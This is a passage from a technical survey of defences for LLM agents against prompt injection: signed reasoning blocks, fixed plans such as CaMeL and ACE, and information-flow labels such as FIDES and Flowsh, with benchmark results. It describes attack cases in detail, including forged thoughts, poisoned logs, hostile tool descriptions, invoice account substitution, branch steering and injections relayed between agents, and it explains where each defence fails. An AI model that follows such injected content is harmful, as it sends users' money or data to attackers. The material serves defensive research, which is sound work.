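Later in 2026, Anthropic's API began verifying that a thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. In the notation above, this is a change from MAC<sub>K</sub>(r) to MAC<sub>K</sub>(c, r). The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

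Anthropic says it made the change to prevent illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. A user who rewrote the earlier messages could trick Claude into revealing the reasoning sealed in a later block. The announcement does not present the change as a defence against prompt injection, so any such protection is a side effect.

The check causes problems for harnesses that rewrite earlier messages for good reasons, such as to shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools. Anthropic offers a compaction service that summarises older turns on its own servers, and a way to add or remove tools without editing earlier turns. Developers can also choose to have the API drop the affected blocks, carry on and list the dropped blocks in its response. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because Claude may use many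 more tokens without its earlier reasoning.

The choice between returning an error and dropping the block affects security. Suppose an attacker with write access changes Dana's address in the stored request after Claude's first call. With the error setting, the next request fails, but if the API drops the block, Claude continues from the altered request without the reasoning it based on the original. A developer who wants to detect tampering should keep the error setting, or stop the agent whenever the API reports a dropped block.

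Even the strict setting leaves gaps. Albert points out that the API accepts a history from which someone has removed the thinking blocks, and then it has nothing to compare the earlier messages with. The strict setting also doesn't cover text after the last thinking block. The API accepts some assistant text and tool calls that Claude never wrote, and the developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, tells developers to add turns from another company's model at the end of the history as assistant text and tool calls.

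On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. This probably protects against a poisoned log better than the check on earlier messages does. Such a log can include the whole conversation that produced the hostile block, so a victim who continues it with the same system prompt and tools would pass that check. The API would still drop the block because it came from the attacker's account.

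### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6.2, also as a safeguard against distillation. Its API removes a reasoning item if someone has edited or inserted content before it, or if the developer's identifier for the end user has changed. The request continues without the reasoning, so an attacker's edit to the history stays in place unless the harness checks for the removal notice. A developer can also let OpenAI store the conversation and refer to it by an identifier. An intruder in the developer's database then can't affect the model by editing a local copy.

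Google's *Thought signatures* describes a looser arrangement for Gemini 3. The harness must return each tool-calling step with its encrypted signature, but only during the current turn, which begins with the user's latest message. Google also documents placeholder values that skip validation, for calls that came from another model or that the harness made itself. Google strongly discourages using them, but anyone who can write to the history could attach one to a call that Gemini never made. A separate *Thought signatures* page, for Google's cloud service, says the stricter rules in Gemini 3 are meant to improve tool calling. The rules seem designed to catch developers' mistakes more than attacks.

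| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the harness sends back | Thinking blocks with encrypted reasoning | Encrypted reasoning items | Encrypted thought signatures, mainly on tool calls |
| Tie to earlier messages | On seven recent models, for some or all accounts | From GPT-6.2; deleting whole items doesn't by itself count as a change | None documented |
| Tie to an account or user | On four recent models | To the organisation, and from GPT-6.2 to the end user's identifier | None documented |
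| If the check on earlier messages fails | An error, or a dropped block if the developer chooses | The API removes the reasoning and continues | Not applicable |
| Stated purpose | Preventing distillation | Preventing distillation | Keeping the model's reasoning available between steps |

People who run open-weight models have no outside company to verify the reasoning record. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* leaves the operator to decide whether to keep or drop the reasoning at each step. That access let Napa and colleagues place edited reasoning in open models. An operator could have its own server add a MAC to the stored reasoning, which would help against an intruder who can reach the chat database but not the key. Because the operator holds the key, the MAC would not assure users that the operator had left the reasoning unchanged.

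### Attacks that a valid signature does not stop

| Attack | Does signed reasoning stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a saved reasoning block | Yes | The code no longer matches |
| Moving a genuine block to another conversation | Only if the provider ties it to its conversation or account | The block itself is unchanged |
| Putting a forged thought in a web page | No | The page arrives as a tool result, which needs no signature |
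| Editing an unsigned plan file | No | The provider has no code to compare it with |
| Getting the model to repeat a false claim in its own thought | No | The model really did write the thought |

The signature controls what enters the reasoning slot but doesn't affect how the model reads text elsewhere. Ye and colleagues found that many models treat text written in a reasoning style as their own wherever it appears.

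The last row of the table is the hardest to fix. If Claude accepts the false notice of Dana's new address in the minutes and repeats it in a thought, the server seals that thought, and it passes verification on the next call. The code proves only that the model wrote r after receiving c. No calculation on c and r can determine whether Dana's address has changed or whether the user would want the summary sent there.

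Anthropic advises developers who remove injected text from a conversation to also remove every thinking block that follows its first appearance. The reasoning in those blocks is genuine but may repeat what the injection claimed. Kim and colleagues' results support this advice, since most of the attacks that persisted after their source was cleaned depended on what the agent had already written.

Where a prefix check applies, it partly automates the removal of reasoning that followed a hostile tool result. If a developer rewrites the result, the API will reject or drop the thoughts that came after it. But OpenAI's rule has an exception for deleting whole items, so a developer who deletes the hostile result and its call, and edits nothing else, may leave the reasoning about it in the context.

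### Signing plans and notes

A harness could apply the same method to stored plans and memories. When the agent saves a plan P, the harness would compute

t = MAC<sub>K</sub>(user, task, version, P)

and refuse to load any plan whose code doesn't match. This would have stopped the extra steps that Patlan and colleagues wrote into Agent-E's stored plan. The user and task fields keep an attacker from reusing a valid plan from somewhere else. The version number prevents a rollback, in which the attacker restores an older plan that the harness really did sign, provided that the harness keeps the current number where the attacker can't change it.

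OpenAI already does something close to this when its API compacts a conversation. The item it returns contains encrypted content, as a reasoning item does.

The model is a poor choice to hold the signing key, because an injection could cause it to sign something or reveal the key. If the harness runs on a company's server, the key can stay there, out of reach of an intruder who can write only to the database. Protecting the key is much harder on a personal computer. In Cisco's attack on Claude Code, the malicious package ran under the user's account, so it could probably have read any key that the agent could read and used it to sign false memories. The provider could hold the key instead, but would then have to handle every save. Even then, malicious code with that much access to the user's computer might prompt the agent to save the false memory in the normal way.

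Signing also conflicts with how people use these files. Coding agents keep plans and project instructions in plain text partly so that developers can read and correct them. A developer's edit would fail the signature check just as an attacker's would, so the harness would need to show the user the change and ask for approval before signing the file again.

Signing does not catch false notes that the agent is tricked into saving itself. In the MemGhost attack, one email got a personal agent to write a false memory through its ordinary tools. A harness that signed every saved note would have signed that one too, and the false memory would have passed verification in every later session.

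## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

A signature can't protect a plan that the agent wrote after reading a hostile web page. Another group of defences has the agent write its plan when it has seen only the user's request, and prevents anything the agent reads later from changing that plan.

### What the planner reads

Let g be the user's goal, x the untrusted content that tools return during the task, and P the planner. The defence requires

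π = P(g),

where π is the plan. The harness then carries out π, and x only supplies data for steps that π already contains. If the plan has no branches, the same tools run in the same order whatever x says, even if the model is very bad at recognising attacks. If the planner reads x first, as in the PlanFlip tests, the plan is P(g, x) and an attacker can try to change any step.

Many agents have a separate planner and still show it the results. Agent-E's planner, for example, reviews progress after every step. Such a planner chooses each new step as

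s<sub>t+1</sub> = P(g, o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>),

where each o is an observation from an earlier step. An attacker who controls one observation can influence every step that follows, and handing those steps to a separate executor makes no difference.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem on IsolateGPT, which runs each third-party app in its own isolated environment. IsolateGPT's planner writes a detailed plan before any app runs, but the system keeps only the plan's list of apps. A second model then picks each step after reading the raw output of the apps that have already run. The researchers asked the system to get the fare for a journey from two apps, MetroHail and QuickRide. The apps never communicated directly, but the same model read the output of both. QuickRide's output contained an instruction to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, and the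 user received the false figure. In another attack, one app's output contained a claim that all fare apps were compromised, and the system stopped before it ran the other app.

### From a list of steps to a program

The simplest design that keeps untrusted content away from the planner is plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a fixed list of tool calls before reading any of that content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wants today's schedule sent to a manager. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the manager. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both. It can still change the body of the email, which the model writes after reading the calendar.

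The guarantee also depends on the executor. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for developers, notes that the executor can be anything from a simple loop to a complete ReAct agent that works on one step at a time. A ReAct executor given the step "research this supplier" chooses its own tool calls as it reads, so the plan constrains it only loosely. The guide recommends giving the executor only the tools that the current step needs. An agent adding up a total then can't send an email until the plan reaches the email step.

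In the two-model pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which can't call tools. The quarantined model's answers could still carry an injection, so the privileged model receives only the names of the variables that hold them. To email someone whose address appears in a document, the privileged model asks the quarantined model to store the address under a name such as ADDRESS, then calls the mail tool with ADDRESS as the recipient. Ordinary software fills in the real address when the call runs.

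PlanGuard also keeps retrieved text from its planner, but it uses the plan only to check an agent that reads everything. In the two-model pattern, the harness carries out the plan.

### CaMeL, from request to tool call

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it.

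*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-line example in which the agent finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting.

| Stage | What happens | Origin of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes the program | The user and the tool developers |
| Line 1 | The interpreter calls the chat tool and stores the channel's messages | Untrusted, from anyone in the channel |
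| Line 2 | The quarantined model reads the messages and returns one value in the form of an email address | Untrusted, because it derives from the messages |
| Line 3 | The interpreter prepares to send the meeting time to that address | The text is trusted; the address is not |
| Policy check | A short function inspects the tool, the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or refuses the call | |

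A hostile message in the channel can't add a fourth line to the program, but it might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The policy check exists for this case. One of the rules Nikolaou and colleagues list allows direct messages only to trusted recipients, which would stop the outgoing message from reaching the attacker. The rule would also block the message when the address really is Bob's, because that address comes from the same channel.

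In CaMeL, the fixed program protects control flow (which tools run and in what order), and the policies protect data flow (which values reach those tools).

### Security and task completion

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effects of the two mechanisms by running CaMeL with and without its policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack and paired each task with nine attacks. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the last column excludes them.

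| Policies | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

The fixed program stopped nearly all the attacks without any policies. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would not normally include. Adding the policies stopped the last five successful attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The sample of 16 tasks is small, but the drop was about the same on both models. Garby and colleagues also cite a test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in which CaMeL with policies completed only 7 of 21.

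These runs included no undefended agent, so they don't show how much the fixed program itself lowers performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for systems in which one agent assigns work to others. Giving every agent CaMeL without policies lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points.

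In tests on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rates without CaMeL were 36.1% and 24.6%. Without CaMeL, Fable 5 followed 1.5% of the injections and GPT-5.5 followed none.

On this benchmark, a developer who added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would lose some task completion for no measured gain in security. The argument for using CaMeL with such a model therefore depends on attacks the benchmark lacks. That argument is reasonable, because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested once they adapted their attacks, and rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker if the planner never reads it.

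CaMeL's privileged model writes code to process results it will never see, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the exact format of every tool's output in advance.

### Gaps in the separation

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in the multi-agent tests passed from one agent to another. In the researchers' main demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the database, a coordinating agent has the results summarised, and a third sends the message. The database contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handle that text as untrusted data and keep to their programs. But the coordinator's program inserts the summary into its request to the third agent, so text that was x for the coordinator becomes part of g for the third agent. The third agent's planner reads the request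 as if it came from a user and includes the extra email in its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for values that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool result. No attack succeeded after the change, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

Garby and colleagues found other gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks values. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the result count as trusted, and programs that write emails do this constantly. The interpreter also updates a variable's record only when the program changes the variable. If a secret causes the program to skip a change, the variable can reveal the secret while still being recorded as public. An attacker can't add code to the plan, so this leak requires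 a planner that happens to write such a program. Both gaps are faults in the software, and Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that its tracking rules are sound.

### Paying the wrong account

The main weakness of a fixed plan is that an agent can follow it correctly and still act on data an attacker has changed, even if the interpreter has no faults. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice and an attacker has replaced the account number in the file, the agent could follow the plan and send the money to the wrong account. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a similar example.

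| Step in the plan | With the genuine invoice | With the altered invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Open the invoice | The file opens | The file opens |
| Extract the amount and account number | $400, Acme's account | $400, the attacker's account |
| Pay that amount to that account | Acme receives $400 | The attacker receives $400 |

The agent used the same three tools in the same order both times, so its control flow was intact, but its data flow was compromised. The plan depends only on g, but the payment's arguments also depend on x, which contained the attacker's number. The file didn't need to contain instructions, so a detector that looks for commands would find nothing, as with the forged data of Choi and colleagues.

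Garby and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested Randori, the agent they built on their alternative to CaMeL. Only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. Both came from one task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. GPT-5.2 ran that combination three times and paid the attacker twice. The low overall rate therefore reflects how rarely the benchmark tests this situation more than how safe the situation is. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo was this same case, which CaMeL's developers considered outside the threats they had set out to stop.

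A policy that refuses any account number from an untrusted file would block the attack, but also every genuine invoice. WithSecure's advice to build checks into tools is more useful here. The payment tool could compare the account number with the one the company already has on record for Acme, and prompt the user to confirm any difference. A new supplier has no earlier record, so somebody has to verify the number another way, for example by telephone.

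Stricter formats help with some kinds of data. In another pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a separate model reads each file in a folder and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still be misclassified as an invoice, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction. A strict format doesn't stop an attacker from substituting an account number, because the attacker's number is as valid in form as Acme's.

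Wrong values can also leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a fixed plan in which the quarantined model reads private notes and drafts a reply. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can get the model to quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends.

### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

Some decisions depend on untrusted content in ways the planner can foresee. If the user wants invoices below $500 paid and the rest sent to a manager for approval, the planner can write both branches in advance. The user's goal then fixes the set of possible paths, and the invoice amount determines which one the agent takes. An attacker can still avoid the manager's review by submitting an invoice for $499.

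Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Plans for such agents often include a branch that closes a cookie notice if one appears. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped the attack for one type of advertisement but not for another. A policy is hard to write in this setting because the tool is given only the coordinates of a click, not what the click will do.

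Which branch a plan takes can also reveal information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer about some private notes. An injection makes the answer depend on the notes' contents, so an attacker who can see which branch ran learns something about the notes. Labels that track values but not branches don't detect this leak.

In other tasks, the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AGENTARMOR* that designs which separate planning from execution can't handle such requests. But both models that Garby and colleagues used to run CaMeL did handle them. Asked to follow the instructions in a file, each model wrote a program with a branch for each tool and let the file's contents decide which branches to run. The program was fixed before the agent opened the file, but the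 file's contents could still trigger any tool. Without policies, this led to one successful attack on each model that the fixed plan should have made impossible. A plan written from g alone therefore protects the user only if it also limits what untrusted content can make the agent do.

### What replanning reopens

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most tasks that failed under CaMeL did so because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it discovers it needs one. Del Rosario and colleagues describe the usual remedy as replanning, in which the planner looks at what went wrong and writes a new plan. How much this weakens security depends on what the planner learns before it tries again.

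| What the planner learns | What an attacker can influence |
|---|---|
| The tool results so far | Any step of the new plan |
| Only whether a policy blocked the last attempt | One yes-or-no signal per attempt |
| The result of a check on the plan before any tool ran | Nothing, because no untrusted content exists yet |
| The results of a practice run with invented data | Nothing, provided the invented data is trusted |

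Showing the planner the full results turns P(g) back into P(g, x). An error message that quotes the file that caused the error is also a tool result. CaMeL retries failed programs and censors the error messages that its planner sees. Garby and colleagues point out that the retry loop runs outside the interpreter, so the interpreter doesn't track what each failure reveals. A single failure reveals very little, but an attacker who can cause repeated failures could extract a secret one bit at a time.

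CaMeLoT revises the plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a map of its possible paths, then uses a model checker to search every path for rule violations. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, and the agent's plan leaves this out. The checker returns the path that lacks approval, and the planner adds the missing step. The feedback contains only the plan and the rule, so an attacker can't influence it. However, the check can't detect in advance that a file will be missing.

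Randori's planner tests and revises its program in a simulated bank as many times as it needs to, and the final version then runs once with the real tools. This avoids the risk that a retry will repeat a payment that has already gone through. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks, compared with 66.7% for CaMeL without policies, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The simulation has to resemble the real environment closely, which is easier for a bank account with eleven tools than for the open web.

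### Hostile tool descriptions

A planner usually needs to know which tools exist, so the plan is P(g, T), where T is the set of tool descriptions. CaMeL adds the format of each tool's output to T. If an outside developer writes part of T, that developer can influence the plan before the agent opens any files. Li and colleagues showed this on IsolateGPT with a description of QuickRide containing an instruction to leave out MetroHail. The planner followed the instruction, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare.

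ACE, the system Li and colleagues propose, removes T from the first stage of planning. A model reads only the user's request and invents the abstract tools it would need. For a request to load a file and summarise it, these might be a document loader and a text summariser. The model then writes a program that uses them, which fixes the control flow. In the second stage, ACE matches each abstract tool with the installed apps. It considers every pair separately, so QuickRide's description can't affect the decision about MetroHail. ACE also checks that the program won't send private data to an app without clearance for it. Finally, it runs each app in an isolated environment.

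A dishonest description can still help an app get chosen. When several apps fit, ACE prefers the combination that needs the fewest privileges, and chooses at random if there is a tie. Each app's developer declares its privileges, so a hostile app that asks for very little may have an advantage. If chosen, it could return a false fare, but it couldn't exclude its competitors from consideration or add steps to the plan.

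In tests on the 1,054 InjecAgent cases, none of the attackers' tools ran, because ACE is designed never to show an app's output to the models that plan. As with PlanGuard, the benchmark mainly tests whether an attacker can introduce a new tool and does little to test for false values.

ACE selected and ran the right app in 75.2% of cases with its best pair of models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and in 47.2% with GPT-4o in both roles. Li and colleagues give no figure for an undefended agent, so it is unclear how much the defence lowers the success rate. Even with the best pair, about 18% of cases failed because ACE didn't match the abstract tool with the right app. Girrens and Wang, who offer the same kind of planning as an option in SPA, also found that matching was its main limitation.

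### Whether fixed plans are too rigid

The usual objection to all these designs is that agents are useful because they adapt. Computer use seems the hardest case, since an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues argue that screens are more predictable than they seem and that a planner can prepare for most of what might appear. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan never ran.

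The paper reports that the defended agents keep up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, it completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 on the first attempt. A person using the agent would usually get something closer to the first-attempt result, because benefiting from repeated attempts requires someone to recognise which one worked and undo the others. The paper also reports a 19% improvement for a small open model when it is allowed three attempts. On its first attempt, that model completed 51 tasks with the defence, compared with 60 without it. The results show that fixed plans can work for computer use, which had been in doubt, but the loss in performance is still large.

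The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. A version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many. Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, calls the planner again at every step with the tool results hidden.

Better models may reduce the loss, because a stronger planner anticipates more. Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest this, although they tested only five models and the trend was not perfectly consistent. Some failures will be harder to remove. In several of their runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The program had no check for substitutions and continued with the wrong data, which an agent that read the result might have noticed.

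Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss of flexibility. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable security, and advise developers to build agents for particular jobs, with only the freedom each job requires. This suits a company that pays invoices or answers customers' questions, because it can write and test the necessary branches once. It works less well for a personal assistant, whose user may well ask it to read an unfamiliar email and deal with whatever it contains.

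## Tracking untrusted content up to the moment of action

An assistant that has to deal with whatever an email contains can't settle its plan before reading the email. It has to replan as it reads, so hostile text will sometimes influence its reasoning. Information-flow control allows for this by having the harness label every piece of data, update the labels as the data spreads, and check them when the agent tries to use a tool. The model may believe a false claim in the email, but the harness has a record that the model read untrusted text and can block any resulting payment or message.

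### Labels the model cannot change

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2025, divides the harness into a planner and a planning loop. The planner is ordinary code that receives the latest message and chooses whether to query the model, call a tool, or finish. The planning loop then carries out that action. Every tool call goes through the loop, so a check placed there works with any planner.

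Each piece of data has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>,

where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

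It is hard to tell which parts of the context a model used, so by default everything it writes, including its thoughts, takes the combined label of everything it has read. If the minutes contain a false notice of Dana's new address and the model repeats it in a thought, that thought is untrusted, even though a signature on it would be valid.

Before a tool runs, the loop checks the call against a policy. A trusted-action policy allows the call only if the decision to make it depends entirely on trusted data. A permitted-flow policy allows the call only if every recipient may read the data it sends. For some tools, a call needs to satisfy only one of these policies. With such a tool, an agent that has read nothing untrusted may send a private file to an outsider, because the user presumably wanted that. After reading a stranger's email, the agent can send the file only to people who already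 have access.

### The email to Dana, with labels

Suppose the policy for the mail tool requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message body. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent whose harness tracks labels.

| Step | Ordinary agent with labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | Context: T | Context: T |
| The file tool returns the minutes | The text enters the context, which becomes U | The harness stores the text in a variable labelled U and shows the model only the variable's name; context stays T |
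| Summary | The model writes it; label U | A separate model without tools reads the variable and writes the summary into another, labelled U; context stays T |
| Proposed email | Decision U, recipient U, body U | Decision T, recipient T, body U |
| Policy check | Refused | Allowed |

The ordinary agent can't send the email even if the minutes are harmless and the address is right. FIDES can send it because its main model took Dana's address from the request and never read the minutes. An attacker who wrote part of the minutes can still distort the summary.

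FIDES hides a value only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, so trusted fields stay visible to the model. Its planner can also open a variable when the next step depends on the contents, which CaMeL's planner can't do. The context then takes on the variable's label.

For some decisions, the model needs very little of the hidden text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in recent emails, the separate model can answer with just yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but the harness also records its type, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests.

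### What the checks stopped and what they cost

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With its policy checks off, FIDES allowed 21, because the model could read a variable containing hostile content and then continue acting. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

The zero depends partly on how the researchers labelled the data. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A developer with a real mailbox has no list of attacks to work from, and an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted could pass the check.

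The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the simple average of the other four.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
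| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks. But it completed about 34 points fewer than the ordinary agent with no checks, which is the agent most people would be replacing. With the reasoning model o1, also from 2024, FIDES's lead under the checks grew to 16 points, mainly because o1 handled variables better.

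Many of the remaining failures were deliberate refusals. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and opening the file makes the context untrusted. In other cases the model made an unnecessary call that returned untrusted data. One success was partly luck. The agent was asked to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious. It saw only amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password without reading the hidden descriptions.

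### Label creep

Once the ordinary agent has read the minutes, its context never becomes trusted again. If the user next asks it to book a meeting room, that call also carries the label U, although the minutes have nothing to do with it. The harness must refuse the call or ask the user. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this label creep.

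A simulation without a language model tested how much a better arrangement of agents would reduce the spread of labels. Splitting the work among more agents reduced it, because each agent has its own context. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Routing messages through a central coordinator increased the spread, since the coordinator picked up labels from every agent. Even the best possible arrangement left some unrelated calls with a restrictive label. The simulation counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much useful work a real system would lose.

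### Estimating which text mattered

Label creep would shrink if the harness could trace which earlier text influenced each call. AgentArmor, from Wang and colleagues at ByteDance, tries to infer this from the record of the run. Before a tool executes, it turns the record into a graph of prompts, observations, tool calls and data. It uses a language model to infer from the earlier material, including the agent's thought, which prompts or observations led to the choice of tool and which supplied each parameter. A registry adds effects missing from the record, such as the folder that a download command creates. Labels then spread along the graph's links, and AgentArmor stops the run if a link breaks a rule.

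If the user asks the agent to remind everyone attending a meeting, the graph links the choice of the mail tool to the user's request and the addresses to the calendar result. The decision to send can therefore remain trusted even though the agent has read untrusted text. In AgentDojo tests on models from 2024 and early 2025, AgentArmor reduced attack success from 41% to 3%, while task completion fell from 73% to 72%. In the same comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed 48% of tasks.

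This precision weakens the guarantee. The harness still applies fixed rules, but a language model guesses the links they check, after reading the attacker's text and a thought that the text may have shaped. An injection that persuades this model that the user's request explains a hostile call would remove the link the rules need. Wang and colleagues describe AgentArmor as insensitive to adaptive attacks but report no test against one, and they concede that mistakes in the model's reasoning could let an attack bypass the defence. AgentArmor also detected only 40% of successful attacks in a category of plainly stated commands. The researchers attribute this to tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

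*Sightline* (2026) takes a statistical approach to the same problem and limits how often its estimate may miss a real influence. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of runs. A policy like FIDES's then blocked all 34 attack calls in the test, but with so few calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

The default rule is also inexact in the other direction. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which proposes a rival tracker, reports that FIDES flagged 94 of 140 scenarios in which nothing untrusted had spread, and missed 23 of 40 in which untrusted data influenced the agent's choice of action without appearing in a value. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through the agent's choice of tools.

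### Asking the user less often

When the labels don't permit a call, the harness can ask the user. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is therefore unfair to label tracking, because it compares a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that, in practice, would ask a person to approve every consequential step. On AgentDojo, even basic label tracking reduced the number of approvals needed from the user by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss in task completion.

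The Prudentia agent builds on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid opening untrusted variables unnecessarily. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted (U) to trusted (T). If an email lists ten tasks that each require a protected tool, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. It also needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

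Those counts assume harmless data and a user who always approves. In an attack, endorsement makes safety depend more heavily on one decision, because a user who overlooks one hostile line in the email has approved everything that follows from it. Ten separate requests would give the user ten chances to notice, though users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026).

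Flowsh extends label tracking to the command line, where the text of a command may reveal little about what it will do. It runs each command in a sandbox, observes which files and websites the command reads, and updates the label accordingly. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden network requests before anything leaves the machine. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval of every action it can't guarantee is safe, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Task completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. None of the 19 attacks succeeded when the agent ran without approvals, even though the test let the attacker dictate the model's output after the injection.

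Flowsh also stores labels with files, so a note based on an untrusted web page is still marked untrusted when the agent opens it a week later. This would address a weakness behind several of the memory attacks, in which the agent's notes kept no record of their source. However, if an agent loads the same memory file at the start of every session, one untrusted line in that file could make every session untrusted from the beginning.

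### Labels across successive requests

SPA, by Girrens and Wang, keeps saved results away from the planner. For each request, a model writes one complete plan before any tool runs, and a program checks how labels would spread through every step. Steps inside a branch also take the label of the condition that leads to them, so the check covers data that affects which steps run as well as data that the steps use directly. If the check fails, SPA stops without requesting another plan, because repeated feedback could help an unsafe plan pass.

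SPA stores each result as a value, a label, and a description of what the value represents. Suppose the user asks for Acme's invoice on Monday and, on Tuesday, tells the agent to pay it. The planner then sees a description that lists the invoice's fields, but not the invoice itself. If the plan uses the invoice, the harness retrieves the value together with the label it received on Monday. The payment tool can then refuse the account number as untrusted, just as it could have on Monday.

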